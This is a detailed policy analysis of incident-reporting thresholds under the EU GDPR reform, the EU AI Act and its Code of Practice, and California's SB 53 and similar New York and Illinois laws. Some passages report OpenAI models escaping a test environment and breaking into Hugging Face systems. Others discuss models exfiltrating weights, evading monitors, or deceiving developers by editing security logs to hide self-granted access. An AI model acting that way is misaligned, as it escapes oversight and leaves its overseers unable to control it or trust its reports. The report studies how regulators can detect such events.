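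The member governments agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026. Their text adopts the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Companies would report through a single national entry point that also takes reports of cyber-incidents, whereas the Commission had wanted one entry point for the whole EU. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

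The new wording would also exempt some breaches that are not trivial. A company that cannot tell what will happen to the data has to report the breach today. Under the Council's text it could choose not to, because it cannot say that a high risk is likely. Suppose the phone company's lost laptop had held only names, phone numbers and customer account numbers. The company would have to report that today, since someone could use the details for scam calls, but it probably would not have to after the change.

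The Council's threshold for telling the regulator is the same one that already decides when a company must warn the people affected. A company would therefore report only the breaches it judged serious enough to warn its customers about. If it underestimated the risk, it would tell neither its customers nor the regulator. The regulator could then order a warning only if it learned of the breach some other way, as Canada's regulator did with MGM.

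An earlier draft, the May compromise text of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contained some protection against this. Companies would still have to document every breach and be able to show that they had complied. The Board would publish one list of circumstances in which a breach is likely to create a high risk and another of circumstances in which it is not, and would review both at least every three years. The lack of a list would not excuse a company from reporting. Such lists could matter more than the word "high". If the first list included unencrypted devices holding identity documents, for example, a company that lost such a device could hardly argue that the risk was not high.

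The extra day matters less. The May draft appears to have gone back to 72 hours before the governments settled on 96. Hickman, of the law firm White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make very little difference to most companies, because a first report has to be brief and the details follow.

None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament will begin talks once Parliament has agreed its own position, which Cornelißen and Rudl both expect in February 2027. Parliament may be harder to persuade than the governments were. *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) says a draft report from Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR, and *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. The new breach threshold probably has a better chance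 than the more contested parts of the package because regulators support it. Until the institutions agree, companies in the EU must apply the old threshold and the 72-hour deadline.

### Do breach laws reduce harm?

All of these figures count reports. A country could triple its reports without preventing any fraud if customers threw away their breach notification letters and companies kept storing data as carelessly as before.

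The best-known attempt to measure harm is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). US states had passed their breach laws in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in identity theft complaints in a state that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. They used complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. Their model allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

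The paper estimated that adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect on identity theft overall would be smaller, because thieves also steal wallets and post, and trick people into giving details away. It cites an estimate that corporate breaches cause up to 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so a 6.1% reduction would prevent at most about 2% of those thefts.

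There are reasons to treat even this number cautiously. Many victims never complain to the Commission. A breach letter may prompt someone to check a bank statement, find a fraud and complain about it, so a law could appear to increase identity theft while helping people to catch it. A company that has to write to its customers in California may also write to customers in states without a law, which would benefit those states and make the laws look less effective than they are. An earlier version of the study, from 2008, covered 2002 to 2006 and found no statistically significant effect, even after allowing for how strict each state's law was.

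Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, also found that breach laws slightly reduced identity theft, using data from 2005 to 2017 and a different statistical method. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none. But both studies mainly address whether having a law helps, and a government choosing a threshold needs to know whether reporting more kinds of breach helps.

Kesari (2023) comes closest to answering that in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, which separates the laws by their provisions. Kesari compared states that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft complaints had previously followed a similar path. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after adoption. A basic duty to notify consumers had only a small effect. A duty to notify a state regulator reduced the rate of identity theft complaints by about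 10%, while laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased that rate by about 4%.

The last result is the most direct evidence that a threshold can be too low, but it has the same weakness as the earlier work. More letters go out in a state without a harm test, and more letters could produce more complaints without any more theft. States also choose their provisions in bundles, so the effect of any one provision is difficult to isolate. Either problem could account for a difference as small as 4%.

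The finding about regulators is harder to dismiss, because a report to a state official does not by itself inform victims. Kesari argues that some provisions work by making companies invest in security rather than by helping consumers protect themselves. This matters for AI incidents, where reducing harm often depends mostly on the report to an authority. The finding is one estimate from another field, though, and an authority that never followed up on reports might not have the same effect.

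### Evidence for notice fatigue

The OECD's worry that people tire of notices is plausible, but researchers have not tested it much.

Surveys show that some people ignore breach notices and many do not. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found in a 2014 survey that about a third of Americans who had received a notice did nothing. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) surveyed about 2,000 American adults, roughly a quarter of whom remembered receiving a notice in the previous year. Of those, 62% said they had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. That rate is high for people thought to be tired of notices, but anyone who threw a notice away unread would probably not have remembered it, and so would not have been counted as a recipient.

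A test of fatigue would have to compare people who had received one notice with similar people who had received ten, and neither survey did that. People may also ignore a notice because it is badly written, or because it arrives months late and offers them nothing useful to do, and raising the threshold would not fix those problems.

Many people do not know about breaches of their own data. Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, showed 413 people the known breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had been unaware of 74% of those breaches. Some had probably overlooked or forgotten a notice, and in other cases the company may never have sent one. Fatigue could explain only the overlooked or forgotten notices, and a higher threshold would increase the number of breaches for which no notice is sent.

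## What triggers a report under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two separate duties to report serious incidents. One applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or as a safety part of a product such as a lift. The other applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The maker of a CV-screening tool would normally report to a national regulator, while a company that trains a model like the ones behind ChatGPT reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

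Both duties rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes in full. It covers any incident or malfunction in which an AI system causes, "directly or indirectly", one of four kinds of harm:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
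3. a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the predicted harm in most breach laws, everything on this list has to have happened already.

### What counts as serious

The Act does not define most of these terms, and DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised them as vague. The Commission has drafted guidance to make them usable for high-risk systems.

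Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, even if they recover fully. It also includes needing an operation to prevent a lasting injury, even if the operation succeeds. Serious psychological illness counts too.

A disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible to trigger a report. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity for six hours and engineers then restored it, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include contamination of water, loss of specialised equipment that is not readily replaceable, and loss of patient records that cannot be reconstructed.

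The fundamental rights item doesn't contain the word "serious", but the Commission reads it narrowly. A company would report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that need no action, a concern the OECD raised earlier about data breaches. This is also the only item on the list that doesn't require an injury or a loss. For example, a recruitment system that rejects women breaks discrimination law even if they all find better jobs elsewhere.

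Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose. A van that will never drive again would count, but a dented door would not. The draft adds that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which seems redundant because unusable property has usually lost far more value than that.

### Showing that the AI system caused the harm

Under the Commission's draft, an AI system has caused a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without the system's failure. The failure can be several steps removed from the harm. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading and sends the patient home untreated, the system indirectly led to the harm even though the doctor made the decision.

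In another of the draft's examples of indirect cause, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a bank then refuses them a loan. One wrong refusal probably would not be reportable, though, because it isn't a breach of fundamental rights on a large scale.

The draft excludes harm caused by unexpected use or unexpected errors by the people operating the system. If a nurse typed one patient's symptoms into another patient's file, the software company could argue that it had nothing to report.

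Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The test considers how likely it is that the system caused a harm that has already occurred, so the likelihood of future harm is irrelevant.

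"Immediately" has an outer limit, which depends on what happened:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement"
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that affects interests shared by people in several member states, such as public health. The definition includes acts that are "likely to harm" those interests. But in the Commission's view, a company has to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident, so likely harm alone would not trigger a report.

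The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank. It is unclear whether a hospital's awareness starts the reporting period for the software company, or only for the hospital when the hospital itself must report. A careful company would count from the date either of them first became aware. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, as under the GDPR.

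All of these readings are provisional. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September, nearly two months late, and accepted comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Several passages of the draft were unfinished, with bracketed ellipses in place of examples. Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

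### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The lack of final guidance matters less because the duty for high-risk systems has almost no practical effect yet. In July 2026, the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. Until the first of those dates, no system is legally high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under Article 73. Deployers' duty to pass on news of incidents starts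 on the same dates.

Another part of the amending regulation makes it very hard to argue that a regulator could apply Article 73 now to a system that will obviously be high-risk later. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin falls under the Act only if its provider significantly changes its design afterwards. It would be odd if the provider had to report incidents in 2026 but not in 2028.

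This exemption could last for years. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2029 without having to report incidents, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts depends largely on which software updates count as a significant change, and companies that would rather not report will have a reason to understate how much their updates change.

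The amending regulation also changed who receives some of the reports. From the start of the high-risk rules, a provider will report to the AI Office instead of a national regulator in these cases:

- The same company, or another company in its group, developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it runs on.
- The system is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

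For example, if OpenAI sold a recruitment tool that ran on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. A Spanish start-up that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would report to the national regulator where the incident happened. National regulators remain responsible for some systems even when the same company develops both the model and the system, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, courts and some uses by police and banks. When the AI Office receives a report, it has to promptly pass the information to the regulator in the country where the provider or its representative is based.

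### A triage failure in March 2028

A hospital case shows how the parts of the duty work together once it applies. Suppose a Dutch company launches a triage system in January 2028, and a hospital in Ghent uses it to rank people arriving at its emergency department. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. On Monday 6 March, the system ranks a man with chest pain as low risk. He waits four hours and dies of a heart attack.

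Nobody suspects the software until Thursday, when a doctor reviewing the death notices the ranking. The hospital has now identified a serious incident, and as the deployer it must immediately inform the company and then the Belgian regulator. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours, so the hospital emails the company on Friday 10 March.

The company checks its logs and finds that an update in February made the system ignore blood-pressure readings. A cardiologist thinks the man would probably have lived if a doctor had seen him within ten minutes. The company can't be certain of that, but after a death a suspected link is enough to trigger a report. It must report at once, and no later than Monday 20 March, ten days after it heard from the hospital. If the ten days are counted from when the hospital noticed the ranking, the last day is Sunday 19 March.

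The report goes to the Belgian regulator because the man died in Belgium. Under Article 73, the company must tell the regulator before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause, and the draft lists software updates among the changes to consider. Patients are still arriving, so the company will want to reverse the February update that afternoon. It can do so and still meet the requirement by first sending a short, incomplete report and keeping a copy of the faulty version. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

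Now suppose that a nurse had noticed the man sweating, ignored the ranking and fetched a doctor in time to prevent any serious harm. The logs contain 300 other patients whom the same fault has put in the wrong group since February, and by luck none of them came to serious harm either. The system would probably kill someone by the summer, but the company has nothing to report under Article 73 because the duty starts only once serious harm has occurred.

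The reporting duty changes again if the triage system is legally a medical device, as software that assesses symptoms often is. Article 73 then covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The company would report under the AI Act if the system consistently ranked patients from one ethnic group as less urgent, but it would report the man's death under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That law's definition of a serious incident includes those that might have led to a death, so the company would probably have to report the nurse's near miss too. Whether a regulator hears about the fault before anyone dies could therefore depend on how the company classified its software.

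The AI Act has a similar carve-out for high-risk uses where the provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law. The Commission's draft is inconsistent about how far this carve-out applies to critical infrastructure. Under one passage, a disruption that a provider has reported under cybersecurity law is also a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. Another passage limits AI Act reports about electricity, water and road traffic systems to breaches of fundamental rights. If the second passage is right, the two-day reporting deadline for infrastructure will rarely apply to high-risk systems.

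### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55, which is already in force, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the rules have covered new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

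Article 55's reporting duty concerns the AI model inside a product, but the definition it relies on, in Article 3(49), covers incidents involving an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a coding agent. *Recital 115*, part of the EU AI Act's introductory explanation, connects the two by applying the duty where the model's "development or use" causes a serious incident. If a patient died after a clinic's chatbot told them to take a lethal dose of a drug, the company that trained the underlying model might have to report the death, even if it had no dealings with the clinic.

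The article also sets no reporting deadline in days. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. Commitment 9 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers incidents.

| What the AI contributed to | High-risk systems, Article 73 | General-purpose models, Code of Practice |
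|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate clock |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | Not a trigger by itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

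The Code's reporting deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If a developer reads about a death in the newspaper on 1 June and learns on 15 June that the chatbot in the story ran on its model, it has until 25 June to report. As under Article 73, a reasonably likely link is enough.

A deadline like this would reward developers for not looking for incidents, so signatories also commit to reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents to them. This partly solves the problem that the harm usually happens outside the developer's own systems, although it would be difficult to catch a developer that searched half-heartedly.

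The first report describes the harm and who suffered it, the events that led to it, the model's involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has found. These could include data on near misses, although a near miss does not trigger a report by itself.

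The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow Commitment 9. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is the initial, intermediate or final one. This omission is minor but annoying, because the system relies on sending several versions. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice.

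In November 2026, the Commission directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission should not have needed to ask for the number if the companies had reported every incident it cared about. The companies may have judged some incidents to be below the threshold, or the Commission may have wanted to know about events that nobody had to report.

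In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made that incident reportable but might not cover the next one.

### Where the Code goes further than the Act

Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, a trigger that has no counterpart in Article 3(49). The Code expressly includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. A signatory would have to report stolen weights even if the thieves had not used them and the theft had caused no deaths or infrastructure failures. This is the only place in the EU's AI incident rules where a company reports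 an event mainly because of what may follow from it, as it would under a breach law.

The more natural reading of the Code is that a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if it has caused none of the four harms listed in the Act. The Code lists such a breach alongside death and damage to infrastructure, as a separate outcome with its own deadline, and signatories are meant to interpret the text in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. However, the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that a breach is reportable only if it is also a serious incident under the Act. On that reading, the five-day deadline only shortens the time allowed for reporting breaches that have caused one of the four harms. A company that relied on this argument and did not report stolen weights would be taking a considerable risk.

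A developer that has not signed the Code can make the same argument more strongly. It must still report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, but it never agreed to the five-day deadline or to the list that includes cybersecurity breaches. It can choose another way to comply and argue that "serious incident" means only what Article 3(49) defines. It would then not have to report the June theft until someone used the weights to cause one of the harms listed in that article. It would also have to work out for itself what "without undue delay" means.

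The argument might not succeed. The Commission's draft guidance mentions that it has also published guidelines on how it applies the term "serious incident" to general-purpose models, and the AI Office will probably compare a non-signatory's conduct with what signatories do. Signing offers limited protection, however. The 2026 amending regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and says they create no presumption that a signatory has complied with the Act, although providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A company can currently have reasonable doubts about whether EU law requires it to report the theft of one of the world's most capable models, and whether it has signed a voluntary code makes a real difference to the answer.

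The low threshold for cybersecurity breaches should at least be manageable, because the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety & Security Chapter assumed that the Chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the number could grow. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that amount within a few years unless the Commission raised the cutoff.

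### How this differs from a breach law

A company deciding whether to report an incident with a faulty high-risk AI system considers how severe the actual harm was and whether the system caused it. Unlike a Canadian company that has lost data, it does not consider how sensitive the data is or how probable misuse is. Something like sensitivity does matter earlier because, before any incident, the Act classifies AI systems by how much harm their use could do. A film recommendation system, for example, never becomes subject to Article 73, however badly it performs.

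A company that doesn't know whether a data breach will harm people has a reason to report it under the GDPR, but uncertainty about future harm has no effect on reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act. Only uncertainty about the cause counts towards reporting under Article 73, and only after someone has been hurt or another listed harm has occurred.

The EU could have drafted the duty more broadly, as it did in NIS2, its cybersecurity law for essential services. NIS2 covers incidents that are "capable of causing" severe disruption as well as those that have caused it, so a water company that stops an attack minutes before its pumps fail may have to report it. If an engineer stops a faulty AI system just before it shuts down the same pumps, the system's provider does not have to report the incident under Article 73.

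One advantage of waiting for actual harm is that a company can't dismiss the harm as speculative. MGM could argue that its breach posed no real risk, but a software company couldn't argue that about a patient who had died. A threshold of actual harm also avoids most disputes over what counts as "real" or "high" risk, though there will be some over "serious" and "irreversible".

It still leaves the company judging its own case. The company in the Ghent example could decide that the man would have died anyway. It has as much to lose from the answer as MGM did, and it holds the logs that would settle the question. The low standard of proof helps, because a company that merely suspects a link has to report. The hospital's separate duty to tell the regulator also helps.

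The larger difficulty is that the trigger fits poorly with the purpose of the duty. The first objective in the Commission's draft is an early warning system that would let regulators spot "potentially harmful patterns". In Ghent, the harmful pattern was that the system had put 300 patients in the wrong group since February. Under Article 73, the regulator would learn of this only after one of them had come to serious harm, unless the company or the hospital chose to disclose it sooner.

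## What triggers a report under California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's SB 53 covers fewer companies than the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Since January 2026, these companies have had to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. Most of the definition depends on harm that has already happened, as in the EU, but one part depends on risk.

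### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of event:

| Event | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | It results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
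| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March and use the model in June to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and notices the theft on the day it happens must report it by 6 March. Under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report anything until the patient is hurt, even if the developer is certain that the thieves mean harm.

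The injury does not have to be severe. A developer would have to report an AI agent that escaped its control and broke a warehouse worker's finger, but not one that escaped and wiped a bank's records, causing $400 million of damage. The loss-of-control part does not cover property damage, and the catastrophic-risk part has a billion-dollar threshold for it. Bodily injury is easy to recognise, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a runaway AI agent is.

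SB 53 does not define loss of control, so a developer could decide that the term does not cover an agent that overstepped its limits but stopped when told to. The law also has no equivalent of the EU's "reasonable likelihood" standard for a causal link, so a developer that only suspects its stolen model was used in an attack has a better excuse for delaying a report in California than in the EU.

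The deception part is the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. For example, a model doing routine coding work inside the company might edit the security logs to hide from staff that it has given itself access to other systems. The developer would have to report this if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would not have to report the same behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, such as a test that tempts the model to tamper with logs. This exception would not seem to cover tampering during a test of the model's chemistry knowledge.

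This is the closest SB 53 comes to Canada's "real risk of significant harm", but it is much narrower. The model has to deceive its own developer, so a model that tricks a stranger's website does not qualify. The harm is also far larger than any covered by a breach law, and SB 53 lists no factors for judging how likely it is, so the developer decides. A safety team could defensibly conclude either that any model that hides from its monitors is more likely to cause a catastrophe, or that the particular model is too weak to cause one.

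A separate chapter of SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Its definition includes theft of model weights that results in damage to property, and it also covers less powerful models. However, it only helps determine which employees the chapter protects. If thieves used stolen weights to empty a company's bank account, an employee responsible for managing that kind of risk would be a protected whistleblower, but the developer would still not have to report the theft.

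### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

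- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as a poison recipe in a chemistry textbook. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

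These conditions exclude a good deal of misuse. If a criminal gang closely directed a model through a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of data, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because it would have had meaningful human oversight. The requirement for a single incident also means that harm from separate incidents is not added together. Ten thousand thefts of $200,000 each would total $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold.

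The definition is less clear about how much harm must occur when a catastrophic risk "materialises". This part mentions only "harm", without a number, though the natural reading is that more than 50 people must have been killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of property lost. If a terrorist used a model's help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and three people died, a state lawyer could argue that those deaths were harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised. A sensible developer would report the attack without waiting for a court to decide. On either reading, a plot that the police stopped before the release would not be reportable under this part.

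### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, which limits its usefulness. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a dam the next morning, the danger would be imminent, but the deadline would not apply because nobody would have been hurt yet. The developer would presumably still call the police.

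Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This secrecy should make developers more willing to describe what went wrong, but people outside government will depend on the office's annual report, required from 1 January 2027, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

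The first annual report may contain little. If it records no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing serious happened, developers failed to report, or events fell below the threshold. The office can't easily find out either, since SB 53 does not require a log of lesser events. Anonymising the data will also be difficult because only a handful of companies train models this large.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have another duty that does depend on risk. They must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. A company that found its unreleased model was getting better at evading its monitors might have to tell the state before anything went wrong. But the summaries describe assessments rather than events,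 so a developer could leave a worrying January incident out of its March summary if the incident didn't change the assessment.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Frontier developers with lower revenue must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

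### How the threshold rose before the law passed

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have given the state more warning. In mid-2025, the California and New York bills both required a report if an unauthorised person gained access to model weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. They also covered incidents in which a model caused more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

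Late amendments narrowed California's bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, explains that the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also required developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, rather than publish the assessments.

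The casualty number moved in the opposite direction. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a threshold of more than 100 deaths, with reports going to the Attorney General. By September the number was 50 and reports went to the Office of Emergency Services. Halving the number probably matters much less than the new requirement for injury. The authorities would hear about an event that killed 75 people even if no developer reported it, but without a report they might never hear about a quiet theft of weights.

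California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. This requirement does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what those companies must report, so correcting that definition is left to the legislature.

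### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a wider trigger. The legislature passed it on 12 June 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). That version defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, and gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident", as the trade association CCIA described it. A safety incident did not have to cause critical harm. For example, theft of a model's weights could qualify if it gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely.

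That would have been much closer to a breach law, because a developer would have had to consider what thieves might do with the weights. The word "demonstrable" might still have exempted some developers from reporting, since a theft by unknown people leaves little evidence of what they intend.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said it brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". A comparison by the accounting firm KPMG gives the same definition of a critical safety incident for California, New York and Illinois, and it counts theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

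New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours, with a "reasonable belief" standard, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer must report if it reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, which in most cases means that somebody has already been hurt. Canada's breach law has similar wording, but the belief concerns a future risk.

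The standard is still useful when the cause is uncertain. If a developer had good reason to think that its stolen model was behind the June attack on the hospital, it would have to report to New York without waiting for proof, but in California it might claim that it had not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident.

Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It is the first of the three laws to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and only the safety framework and audit duties are postponed to 2028, so developers should expect to report incidents from January 2027. The compliance site Tech Jack Solutions gave a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a start date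 of 2028, but it is a weaker source than the law firm and was writing before the governor signed the law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
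| Weight theft without injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The research organisation METR (2026) confirms New York's start date and considers its law otherwise quite similar to California's. From January, a company covered by all three laws will probably prepare its reports to meet the shortest deadline and send much the same text to each state. California would then receive reports sooner than its own 15-day deadline requires.

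However, the shorter deadline adds little if the clock starts late. In the hospital example, the thieves take the weights on 1 March, but the clock starts only when the patient dies in June. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would bring the report forward by twelve days, while requiring a report of the theft itself would bring it forward by three months.

New York has two other advantages. It can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and its regulators can make rules to implement the Act. They might use those rules to explain what "loss of control" means, for example, although regulators can't normally remove a condition that the legislature wrote into the law.

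### What the states can do with a report

California's report form has to cover only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, eventually requires an analysis of the root cause.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the online portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This could help when a victim notices harm that the developer can't see. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but it can choose which reports from the public to review. It will need a way to separate credible reports of serious harm, such as a hacked hospital, from minor complaints.

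*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risk for years, and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The study broadly supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, one of the companies that must file them.

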